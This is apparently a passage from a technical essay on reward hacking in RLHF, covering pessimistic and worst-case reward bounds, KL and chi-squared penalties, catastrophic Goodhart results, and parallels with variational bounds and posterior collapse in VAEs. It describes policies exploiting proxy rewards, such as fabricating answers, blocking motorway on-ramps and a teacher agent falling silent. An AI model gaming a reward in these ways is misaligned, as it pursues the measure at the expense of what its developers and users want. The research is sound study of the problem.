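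On a standard summarisation dataset, the method raised the win rate of best-of-n answers against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also ran PPO on the pessimistic reward without any KL penalty, and the policy performed well despite a large KL divergence from the dataset's distribution. They argue that a KL penalty is too cautious about some good policies that lie far from the data. Their own method can be too cautious as well, because a weight on the fit to the comparisons determines how far the scores may fall. (Methods that keep retraining the evaluator while the policy learns are the subject of a later section.)

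### The worst case among correlated rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues start instead from a definition of a reasonable proxy: a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which for RLHF is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

This definition excludes a reward that was never a sensible proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It is also narrower than the broad sense of reward hacking. The winner among the 100 candidates does not count, because it is better than a random one, even though half of its score is error. In one of their simulations, the proxy is average traffic speed, which normally goes with short journeys. A policy trained on it learned to make cars block the motorway's on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway moved freely.

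In the three-response example, the correlation under the reference is 0.30, so the proxy qualifies, and the fall in true reward at β = 1 counts as reward hacking.

Knowing the correlation makes a genuine lower bound possible. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let a be the policy's improvement in rescaled proxy reward. The first part contributes r × a to the true improvement. The remainder is unknown, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the harm it can do:

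true improvement ≥ r × a − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − a²).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over all responses, minus 1. It penalises large increases in a response's probability far more heavily than the KL divergence does. A KL budget gives no comparable protection when the errors have heavy tails, as the next section explains. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive this bound as the worst case over every reward function with the given correlation, and train policies to maximise it. Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier proved a looser bound, (1/r) × (a − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

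The table converts both bounds back to the original units for the three-response example. The last policy multiplies each response's reference probability by its proxy reward and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 85% good answers and 15% fabrications.

| Policy | Proxy improvement | True improvement | Worst-case bound | Earlier bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty, β = 8 | +0.06 | +0.008 | +0.008 | +0.006 |
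| KL penalty, β = 1 | +2.42 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.68 |
| Proportional reweighting | +1.25 | +0.29 | +0.29 | +0.15 |

Both bounds show the failure at β = 1, which the proxy reward does not. The third policy also happens to maximise the worst-case bound. Its true reward is 0.56, twice the highest that any KL penalty achieved in this example, although it fabricates 15 times as often as the reference. For a single prompt, this kind of reweighting improves the true reward by exactly r × a, whatever the remainder is. With many prompts, the overall correlation may be positive only because both rewards are higher on easy prompts. The proxy might then be useless for choosing between answers to the same prompt.

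The worst-case bound equals the true improvement here only because the example has just three responses. With so few, only two reward functions have the required mean, variance and correlation, and the true one never gives the larger improvement for these policies. With thousands of responses, the bound will usually be much lower than the true improvement.

The theorem also requires the correct r. If we mistakenly took the correlation to be 0.7, the bound at β = 1 would guarantee an improvement of at least 0.15, when the true reward falls by 1.00. This mistake is easy to make because the fabrication appears only once in a hundred responses, so a sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none. The proxy and true rewards agree perfectly on the other two kinds of response, so the correlation estimated from such a sample would be 1 and the penalty would be zero.

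Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, but this search does not measure the correlation. They chose r = 0.4 for RLHF and r = 0.9 for a simulation of insulin dosing. The theorem also assumes that χ² is exact and that the policy never does anything the reference gives zero probability. In training, a second network estimates the divergence, and its estimate can also be too high or too low. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the network in the earlier method had too little training, so policies still visited situations that the reference never reached.

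Laidlaw and colleagues compared policies trained on a penalised proxy with policies trained directly on the true reward, which gives some idea of how much reward is lost. With a chi-squared penalty on the situations reached and actions taken, the penalised policies gained 84% as much over the base policy as those trained on the true reward in the traffic simulation and 86% as much in the insulin one, but only 11% as much in a simulation of pandemic policy. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using the true reward, so a developer without access to it should expect to do worse.

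### How loose is the floor?

With a valid pessimistic bound, the objective again has the form of the ELBO, here the true reward minus a gap. The optimiser can raise this objective by choosing responses with a small gap. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, another has an estimated reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and both estimates are correct. If we subtract two standard deviations, the scores are 0 and 0.6, and the worse answer ranks first because its estimate is less uncertain. If we subtract only one, the scores are 1 and 0.8, and the better answer ranks first.

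More computation can tighten a variational bound, because the model already defines the likelihood and the only difficulty is calculating it. A pessimistic reward is loose because information about what people want is missing. More computation cannot supply that information, so tightening the bound requires more human judgements or stronger assumptions.

Liu, Sun and Zheng tried the second option by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This assumption rules out many implausible worst cases, and the policies trained under it had the best worst-case results among rewards of that form. But their performance declined when the evaluation used features missing from training, while policies trained against the broader set of rewards lost very little.

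## Derivation: what a KL budget can buy, and when it fails

A KL budget caps how far a policy can diverge from its reference. How well this protects the true reward depends on how much the proxy reward can increase within a given number of nats, and on how much of that increase can be error.

### Rate and distortion in a VAE

VAE training involves a similar trade-off between a KL term and performance. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) call the ELBO's KL term, averaged over the data, the rate R. They call the average reconstruction term, with its sign reversed, the distortion D. The average ELBO is therefore −(D + R).

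These quantities bracket the mutual information I between x and z, which is the number of nats that each carries about the other:

H − D ≤ I ≤ R.

Here H is the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on the model. It follows that D + R is at least H. Networks with unlimited flexibility can reach every point on the line D + R = H. At one end, where R = 0 and D = H, the decoder models the data perfectly without using z. At the other, where R = H and D = 0, z encodes every detail. All these models have the same ELBO, −H, so the ELBO can't be used to distinguish a model that doesn't use z from one that relies on it completely.

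Alemi and colleagues demonstrated this on synthetic data. A hidden binary variable took one value 70% of the time and generated noisy observations that carried 0.5 nats of information about it. A VAE trained on the ELBO matched the data distribution almost exactly, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats. They then trained the same model to minimise distortion at a target rate of 0.5 nats. It reached 0.4999 nats, fitted the data equally well and recovered the two hidden groups in roughly the right proportions. Dozens of random initialisations gave essentially the same results.

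The frontier is the lowest distortion achievable at each rate. Training with a penalty weight β minimises D + βR, which selects the point on the frontier where one more nat of rate reduces distortion by β nats. On a straight frontier of slope −1, any β above 1 gives a rate of zero, any β below 1 gives a rate of H, and β = 1 leaves the rate undetermined. Real networks usually have a curved frontier, so β = 1 selects a point, but its position is sensitive to the relative power of the encoder, the decoder and the prior.

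### Reward in place of distortion

In RLHF, reward takes the place of reconstruction, and the frontier is the highest mean reward any policy can achieve at each KL divergence from the reference policy. Varying β moves the optimal policy π* along this frontier, and β is again the frontier's slope, in reward per nat.

As with the ELBO, very different policies can have nearly the same score. In the three-response example at β = 1, the mix of 47% evasive and 53% good answers has an objective J of 0.398 and a KL of 0.13 nats. A policy that always fabricates has a J of 0.395 and a KL of 4.61 nats. Their true rewards are 0.53 and −2, respectively. Logging reward and KL separately would distinguish the two policies but would not show which is better.

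But neither policy is optimal, and two optimal policies can't tie in this way because π* is unique for each β. A VAE's frontier can be straight because the decoder adapts to the encoder, whereas a frozen reward model doesn't adapt to the policy.

The mapping breaks down because the KL measures different things in the two models. In a VAE, the rate limits the information that z carries about x, because the prior p(z) is the same for every x. The reference policy depends on the prompt, so the KL from it does not limit how much the answers depend on the prompt. At a KL of zero, the policy equals the reference, and its answers depend on the prompt as much as the reference's do. Suppose that the reference gives one fixed refusal with probability 1% on every prompt, and that training produces a policy that always gives that refusal. Its answers carry no information about the prompt, yet its KL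 is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

So a heavy KL penalty, which favours posterior collapse in a VAE, opposes a collapse onto one answer for every prompt in RLHF.

### How much reward a nat can buy

Section 2's identity gives a limit on the reward that any policy can gain. For every policy and every β, mean reward minus β times KL is at most β log Z. Let μ be the mean reward under the reference. The reward is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, in the sense that the average of exp((r − μ)/β) is at most exp(σ²/(2β²)) for every β. Substituting this into the identity gives

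gain ≤ β × KL + σ²/(2β).

This holds for every positive β, whatever value the training run used, so we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. That value is β = σ/√(2 KL), and the result is

gain ≤ σ √(2 KL).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this bound. Some statements of it omit the factor of 2, but the constant can't be smaller because a normally distributed reward attains the bound exactly. With σ = 1, a KL budget of 1 nat allows a reward gain of at most 1.41, and 10 nats allow at most 4.47. Doubling the maximum gain requires four times the KL.

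The bound also applies to best-of-n sampling, whose KL is at most log n − (n − 1)/n under mild assumptions. For 100 candidates this is 3.62 nats, which limits the gain to 2.69 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 93% of that limit.

At the exact optimum we can replace the inequality with an equation. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

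r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Averaged over responses from π*, the right-hand side is β KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + β log Z. Averaged over responses from the reference, it is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π*) + β log Z. Subtracting the second average from the first gives

gain = β × [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)].

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves this result. The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the three-response example at β = 1, the two divergences are 1.67 and 0.75 nats, and the proxy reward rises by their sum, 2.42.

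The theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues agrees with the square-root scaling when the reward is normally distributed, although they write that it disproves the scaling. In that case, each divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ²/β, which equals σ√(2 KL). The Jeffreys formula gives the exact gain for any reward at a particular β, but how the gain grows with KL depends on the reward's distribution.

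The gain also equals a covariance under the reference model, so developers can estimate the whole frontier by scoring reference samples before any training. In tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n sampling came close to the estimated frontier, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. The estimate used 10,000 samples per prompt, so it would usually miss an answer that the reference model gives once in a million times, however high its reward.

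All these results concern whichever reward the policy optimises. Mroueh extends the square-root bound to the true reward by assuming that the proxy overestimates it more and more as the policy moves away from the reference. This assumption subtracts a term proportional to a KL divergence from the upper limit on the true gain, so the limit can rise and then fall, as true reward does in some experiments. The fall comes from the assumption about overestimation, not from the KL bound.

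### Heavy tails make reward cheap

The square-root bound fails if very high scores are not rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. For such a reward, Z is infinite at every β, so β log Z no longer gives a finite ceiling and no optimal policy exists.

Suppose we move 1% of a policy's probability onto its highest-scoring answers, which together have a probability of one in a million under the reference. The KL is 0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log 0.99, or about 0.08 nats. If rewards under the reference follow a Pareto distribution with index 2, where the probability of a reward above t is 1/t², these answers all score above 1,000 and average 2,000, so the mean reward rises by about 20. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, the same answers average 4.95 and the mean rises by only 0.05.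 Shifting the whole normal distribution instead would raise the mean by 0.41 for the same KL.

Under the Pareto distribution, even rarer answers are a better bargain.

| Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | KL (nats) | Gain, Pareto reward | Gain, normal reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 20 | 0.006 |
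| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 20 | 0.00007 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) turns this pattern into a theorem. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite mean, then for any reward level M and any KL budget ε, however small, some policy has a mean reward above M and a KL below ε. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

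The proof assigns a total probability of c/t to the answers scoring above t. These answers average more than t, so they contribute at least c to the mean score. The KL is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the total probability of these answers under the reference. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases. To extend the argument to language models, the proof multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on its reward, which leaves the KL unchanged.

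If the true reward has light tails, such a policy is barely better than the reference. In the last row of the table, the average of a sub-Gaussian true reward with σ = 1 can change by at most 0.017 in either direction under the square-root bound, so the policy can't be much worse than the reference either. This protection fails if the true reward has a heavy lower tail, as it might if a rare answer could cause a disaster.

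The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think lowering β is more likely to send both reward and KL towards infinity, which may still improve the true reward. They consider failure more likely when a run holds KL at a fixed target. The optimiser can then raise the proxy by making its rare exploits more extreme, and can free up KL for them by lowering the quality of ordinary answers. It must also find the exploits, and a run that samples 100,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event, unless its updates make that event more likely.

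Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B, for heavy tails. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random token sequences were harder to interpret.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and doing so would raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. This is good evidence against low-KL exploits in that model, but samples of this size provide little information about one-in-a-million events, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. A bounded reward would rule out the theorem's unlimited gains, but it can misstate the goal, for example by giving a stock-trading agent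 no incentive to avoid very large losses.

### When error depends on quality

Light tails are enough to protect the true reward if the error is independent of it. If the proxy is V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error, the factor exp((V + X)/β) in π* splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When V and X are independent under the reference, V therefore has the same distribution under π* as it would after training on V alone at the same β.

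The error still uses up KL. If the true reward V and the error X are independent and normal with equal variance, half the KL budget goes to raising X, and V rises by 71% of what a perfect reward would achieve with the same KL. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V is unbounded and the error is independent and light-tailed, V grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Yet experiments with small reward models, described in the next sections, have found that heavy optimisation lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depend on quality, though they can't rule out heavy tails. They give an example in which the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. Quality V has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle range,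 so selecting harder never finds the excellent answers, even though the proxy scores them without error. The average quality of the selected answers should be 1 in the limit, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because selection still favours the top of the middle range.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask how long a proxy remains useful as we select an ever smaller top fraction of options. They mostly assume independent errors. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and the errors are normal, it ranks the selected options usefully until the fraction is roughly one in 50 billion. With power-law errors, they advise, as a rule of thumb, against selecting less than the top 14%. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. Harm occurs when the errors follow a power law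 with a thicker tail than the goal's.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, selecting on the proxy keeps raising the goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options falls to zero. The paper calls this case benign. It depends on the proxy correlating positively with the goal before selection. If the error is large and strongly negatively related to the goal, selecting on the proxy can lower the goal from the first step, however light the tails are.

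In their second example, the goal is exponentially distributed and large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. Selecting on the proxy drives the goal towards zero, its minimum, and the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter power-law tail. So a heavier tail isn't always worse, because the result also depends on where the large errors fall.

### Distance without direction

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference, but not whether its answers have improved. In the three-response example, a policy that always gives the good answer has a KL divergence of 1.24 nats and a true reward of 1. A policy that fabricates 41.5% of the time and gives the other two answers in the same ratio as the reference has the same divergence, but its true reward is −0.66.

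*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to a model of human text doesn't rule out bad directions when that model only imitates trusted people. A good imitator gives reasonable probability to everything those people do, but it may also give some probability to things they would never do. A policy can therefore have a small KL divergence from the imitator and an infinite one from those people.

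The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave and gives shorter programs more prior weight. For each hypothesis, there is another under which people behave identically until some new event occurs and then pursue the reward. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the first. Data from before the event doesn't change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict it equally well. After the event, a policy can therefore pursue the reward indefinitely with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 × log 2, about 14 nats.

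More training data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so they tested part of the argument in an experiment. An agent played a teacher chatting with a student and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The language model Mixtral generated those replies and was also the reference model. The agent's architecture enforced a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

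With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from establishing this pattern, because after a few silent turns the reference model also predicted silence. The agents with 10 nats did this less often. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's transcripts to those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time, and to those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

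A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent was probably further from real people than from Mixtral. They also found that longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies despite a lower KL per token, so a low KL per token does not rule out a lasting change in behaviour.

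One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. With high probability, the agent's KL from this imitator is at least as large as its KL from the trusted people, so a budget on KL from the imitator also limits KL from the people. The agent must sometimes ask for help, because the pessimistic probabilities add up to less than 1. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model.

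Verifiable rewards have the same problem of direction. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If we swapped the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the accepted answers, every reward, gradient and log entry would stay the same. An update that reduces accepted errors under one labelling can reduce correct answers under the other. So no method that uses only the training record, including the KL penalty, can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

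Suppose the reference gives correct answers 30% of the time and accepted errors 10% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so π* preserves their ratio, and as β approaches zero, correct answers rise to 75% and errors to 25%. Actual training can do worse than this optimum, because a parameter update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. In a language model experiment by Moya and colleagues, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell. Their correction reversed the trend, but it required auditing some accepted answers for correctness.

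### Chi-squared penalties

The usual proposed fix for heavy tails is a penalty on the chi-squared divergence χ², which appeared in the previous section's worst-case bound. Across the table's three rows, χ² stays at about 100 while the KL falls from 0.082 to 0.00015 nats.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves guarantees for RLHF with such a penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) states them in terms of a concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often a policy gives its typical answers than the reference does. The basic reason that χ² helps is again the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If σ_e is the standard deviation of the proxy's error under the reference, the proxy gain and the true gain differ by at most

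σ_e × √χ².

The error can be heavy-tailed and can depend on quality, as long as its variance is finite. A Pareto distribution with index 2 just misses this condition. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) show that no smaller bound holds if we know only the spread of the error. In that case, a rule based on χ² gives the best guaranteed gain. If the errors vary as much as the scores do, no policy guarantees a gain, and the safest choice is to keep the reference policy.

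The chi-squared bound is much looser than necessary when the errors are sub-Gaussian. For a normally distributed proxy reward and a policy 10 nats from the reference on the KL frontier, sub-Gaussian errors with a scale of 1 can account for at most 4.47 units of the gain. The chi-squared bound for the same policy is 22,026. To bring that bound down to 4.47, the policy would have to stay within about 1.5 nats of the reference.

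Bakshi and Bose measured this drop in performance with simulated robots. Their planner generated many action sequences around a policy cloned from demonstrations and weighted them with a learned reward. When the reward was trained on 300 human comparisons, hard search failed to open a drawer in all 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. The safest remedy they tried was a chi-squared rule calibrated on 100 ranked pairs. It kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer task and one other, which prevented most of the damage but was still worse than not searching. It also restricted search too much in settings where search helped, and it couldn't detect a bias that the reward model shared with the person ranking the calibration pairs.

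Lambert reports that a KL penalty was still the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026, and that others often disappear from the next generation of models.

Chi-squared penalties don't distinguish good responses from bad ones either. In the three-response example, always giving the good answer has a χ² of 2.4, and fabricating 41.5% of the time has a χ² of 16.6, although both policies have a KL divergence of 1.24 nats from the reference. Fabrication has the higher χ² because the reference rarely produces it. If the good answer were the rare one, the penalty would fall mainly on it.

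## Experiments in which the model changes to fit the bound

Training can close the gap in a VAE's bound by improving the inference network or, as in the two-state example, by changing the generative model until its true posterior is easy to approximate.

The better model in that example has a likelihood of 0.30, but its ELBO is −1.427 when the approximate posterior is held at 50/50. An alternative model with joint probabilities of 0.14 and 0.14 has a likelihood of 0.28. Its true posterior is 50/50, so its gap is zero and its ELBO is log 0.28, or −1.273. Training on the ELBO therefore selects the alternative. It would favor any model with a 50/50 posterior and a likelihood above 0.24 over the better model, because log 0.24 is −1.427. If the inference network could move to 80/20, the better model's ELBO would rise to −1.204 and training would select it over the alternative.

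### Biased parameters in time-series models

Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*, studied how a model changes to fit the bound, using a model small enough for exact calculation. Variational expectation maximisation alternates between fitting the approximate posterior to the current model and adjusting the model's parameters to raise the bound. Turner and Sahani (2011) later published a book chapter with the same title.

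Turner and colleagues used a model with two hidden signals and two time steps. Each signal carries over a fraction λ of its value from one step to the next and adds fresh noise. We observe only the sum of the two signals, plus observation noise. Under the true posterior, each signal is therefore correlated with itself over time. The two signals are also correlated with each other, because if one contributed more to the observed sum, the other must have contributed less. They compared approximate posteriors that ignore one or both kinds of correlation.

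The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, where λ is 0.9 and the observation noise has variance 0.43. The results are for unlimited data, and each parameter is learned separately with the others fixed at their true values.

| Correlations kept | Gap at the true parameters (nats) | Estimate of λ | Estimate of noise variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both (exact posterior) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
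| Over time only | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| Between signals only | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Neither (mean-field) | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Every approximation underestimates λ, because signals that persist for less time have a posterior with weaker correlations. Moving λ from 0.9 to 0.74 lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.22 nats but narrows the mean-field gap by about 0.49 nats, so the bound rises. The same change shortens the signals' characteristic memory, −1/log λ, from 9.5 steps to about 3.3, so a scientist using this method would conclude that the process changes much faster than it does.

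The mean-field approximation has the loosest bound, yet its estimate of the noise is almost exactly right. Ignoring correlations over time pushes that estimate down, ignoring correlations between signals pushes it up, and here the two errors cancel. Turner and colleagues conclude that a bound is good for learning if its gap varies little with the parameters, whatever the gap's size. But the cancellation is not reliable. When they learned λ and the noise together, the mean-field method lost its advantage and the biases were often very large. Different true parameters could also lead to the same estimates, so one can't correct the bias from the estimates alone.

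They also tested a method that replaces the approximate posterior with a single best guess of the hidden signals. The KL divergence from a single point to the true posterior is infinite, so the method drops that term, and its objective is no longer a bound on the log-likelihood. When this method learned the observation noise, it fitted signals that added up exactly to the observations and shrank the noise variance to zero, which sends the objective to infinity. The variational methods avoided this solution because they average over the hidden signals, and the narrow spike in density at that solution has almost no probability mass.

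Later work found similar biases in other settings. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning for State Space Models using Variational Inference*, Hirt and Dellaportas (2019) simulated 30 series of 100 steps with λ = 0.9. Their method underestimated λ when it used a single particle (one sampled path of the hidden signals), and the bias shrank with 10 and 100 particles. In *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Cheema proves that a mean-field approximation gives an excessively biased estimate of process noise in models that must also learn the dynamics.

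Lopez, Boyeau and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, used probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), a linear model with an exact formula for the likelihood. Training on the ELBO gave a held-out log-likelihood of −17.65, compared with −16.91 for the importance-weighted bound with five samples. In a two-dimensional version, approximate posteriors with larger variance gave more biased parameter estimates, although larger variance often helps when the model is fixed and the only task is to estimate averages under its posterior.

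### What causes posterior collapse?

A collapsed VAE has the easiest posterior to approximate, because the inference network only has to return the prior. Collapse is common in VAEs for text, where the decoder (the network that computes p(x|z)) may perform almost as well when it ignores z. Most early explanations attributed collapse to the KL term, and common remedies such as annealing and free bits weaken that term.

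Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argue in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that the likelihood itself can cause posterior collapse. They analysed a linear VAE, whose decoder multiplies z by a matrix W and adds a constant and Gaussian noise of variance σ². This is the probabilistic PCA model, so they could compare the ELBO with the exact likelihood. A latent dimension has collapsed if its column of W is zero.

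Suppose the data have variance v in a direction that the model doesn't yet represent. Moving a zero column slightly in that direction raises the exact likelihood only if v is greater than σ². If we fix σ² too high, the collapsed solution is a local maximum of the likelihood, because the model treats real variation as noise. If the model also learns σ², the collapsed solution becomes a saddle point except in degenerate cases, and training can escape from it.

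Lucas and colleagues prove that the ELBO adds no local maxima in this linear case. Their proof includes a harmless example of a model changing to fit its bound. The inference network can't represent correlations between latent dimensions, so there is a gap whenever the columns of W are not orthogonal. Rotating the columns towards orthogonality closes the gap without changing the likelihood, so the linear VAE finds the individual principal components, whereas maximum likelihood finds only the space they span. In Turner and colleagues' model, by contrast, changing λ to reduce the gap also lowered the likelihood.

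To test how far the analysis extends, Lucas and colleagues trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. The ELBOs in the table are averages on the training data. For the runs with a fixed σ², they retuned σ² after training and then computed the ELBO.

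| Initial σ² | Collapsed, σ² fixed | ELBO, σ² fixed | Collapsed, σ² learned | ELBO, σ² learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | −1,098 | 74% | −1,022 |
| 1 | 27% | −1,018 | 48% | −1,011 |
| 0.1 | 3% | −1,191 | 29% | −1,025 |
| 0.01 | 0% | −2,091 | 23% | −1,031 |
| 0.001 | 0% | −1,745 | 27% | −1,039 |

A high fixed noise variance causes widespread collapse, as the linear theory predicts. But learning σ² doesn't remove the problem, and the result still depends on its starting value, which the linear theory does not predict. The best model had collapsed in almost half its dimensions, so collapse in some dimensions doesn't necessarily mean a model is bad.

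Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, derived the exact global optimum of linear models for any penalty weight β. A latent dimension remains in use only if

v > β σ²,

where v is now the variance of the component it would represent. With a standard normal prior, the squared length of its column of W is v − βσ². For v = 4 and σ² = 1, this is 3 at β = 1, 2 at β = 2, and zero from β = 4 upwards. Changing the variance of the prior has no effect on the threshold. For a VAE with five latent dimensions on MNIST, the theory predicted that dimensions would collapse one by one as β passed 2.57, 2.84, 3.25, 3.74 and 5.12. The images from a nonlinear VAE lost variety at roughly those values.

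Wang and Ziyin argue that learning σ² does not cure collapse, because complete collapse can still be optimal for some datasets at β = 1. In the linear VAE, the learned σ² at the optimum is the average variance of the directions that the model leaves out, so complete collapse is optimal only if the data vary equally in every direction, which leaves z no structure to represent. At a higher β, complete collapse can be optimal even when the data have structure. For example, it is the linear optimum at β = 2 for data with variances of 1.5 and 0.5 in two directions. Wang and Ziyin think partial collapse can be useful because it removes weak components that may be noise.

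A third account, *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023), proves that the true posterior equals the prior exactly when the latent variable is non-identifiable, meaning that at the fitted parameters every value of z gives the data the same probability. The proof uses little more than Bayes' rule. This result attributes the collapse to the fitted model rather than to the variational approximation, but it doesn't explain why training produces such a model.

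So collapse doesn't require a faulty bound, but this doesn't rule out the bound as a cause of collapse in text models. A linear decoder cannot model structure in the data without z, whereas a sufficiently flexible text decoder can reach the same likelihood with or without it, as Alemi and colleagues showed. Maximizing the likelihood then doesn't favor using z. With an imperfect inference network, maximizing the bound favors ignoring z, because a gap between the bound and the likelihood opens only when the decoder uses z. He and colleagues' explanation, that the inference network learns too slowly, is one version of this.

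### A reward model with a latent variable for each user

Posterior collapse also occurs in reward models. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for every user, even if users want different things. Variational preference learning (VPL), a method from 2024, adds a latent variable z for each user. An encoder reads a few of the user's past comparisons and outputs a distribution over z, and the reward model computes a score r(x,y,z). Training maximises

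average log-probability of the user's choices − β · KL(q(z|user's comparisons) ‖ p(z)).

This objective is an ELBO with a penalty weight, fitted to preference data. If the latent variable z collapses, the reward model again uses the same scores for everyone and no longer represents minority preferences.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that this happens. They used three diagnostics:

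- They counted active units, the latent dimensions whose average value differs noticeably between users.
- They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's comparisons, which creates a fictitious user with opposite tastes. In a healthy model, the mean of z changed sign and its variance stayed the same. In a collapsed model, neither changed.
- They replaced the user's z with a random draw from the prior. In a collapsed model, this made almost no difference to the predicted choices.

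In their main datasets, each simulated user chooses between answers according to GPT-4's scores for one quality. Users in UF-P-2 value either helpfulness or honesty, and UF-P-4 adds users who value instruction-following or truthfulness. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units at any of the three penalty weights, with either of two Llama models. On UF-P-2 it collapsed only at the smallest weight, 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is hard to explain if an excessive KL penalty is the cause.

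The size of the penalty also counts against that explanation. Suppose two equally common types of user always make opposite choices. Without z, the best prediction is 50/50, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats per comparison. A z that identified the user's type would remove nearly all of this loss, and even if its KL were 100 nats, the penalty at β = 3 × 10⁻⁶ would be only 0.0003 nats. Collapse is therefore far from optimal in this case, unlike in a VAE with a powerful text decoder, so it must result from how training proceeds.

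Kim and Kim suggest that noisy choices and complex texts make the encoder's output unstable, so the reward model learns to rely on the prompt and answers alone. Once the reward model stops using z, only the KL term acts on the encoder, and even a weak KL term can move the encoder's output to the prior. In their collapsed runs, the encoder's output carried some signal at first and then drifted to the prior.

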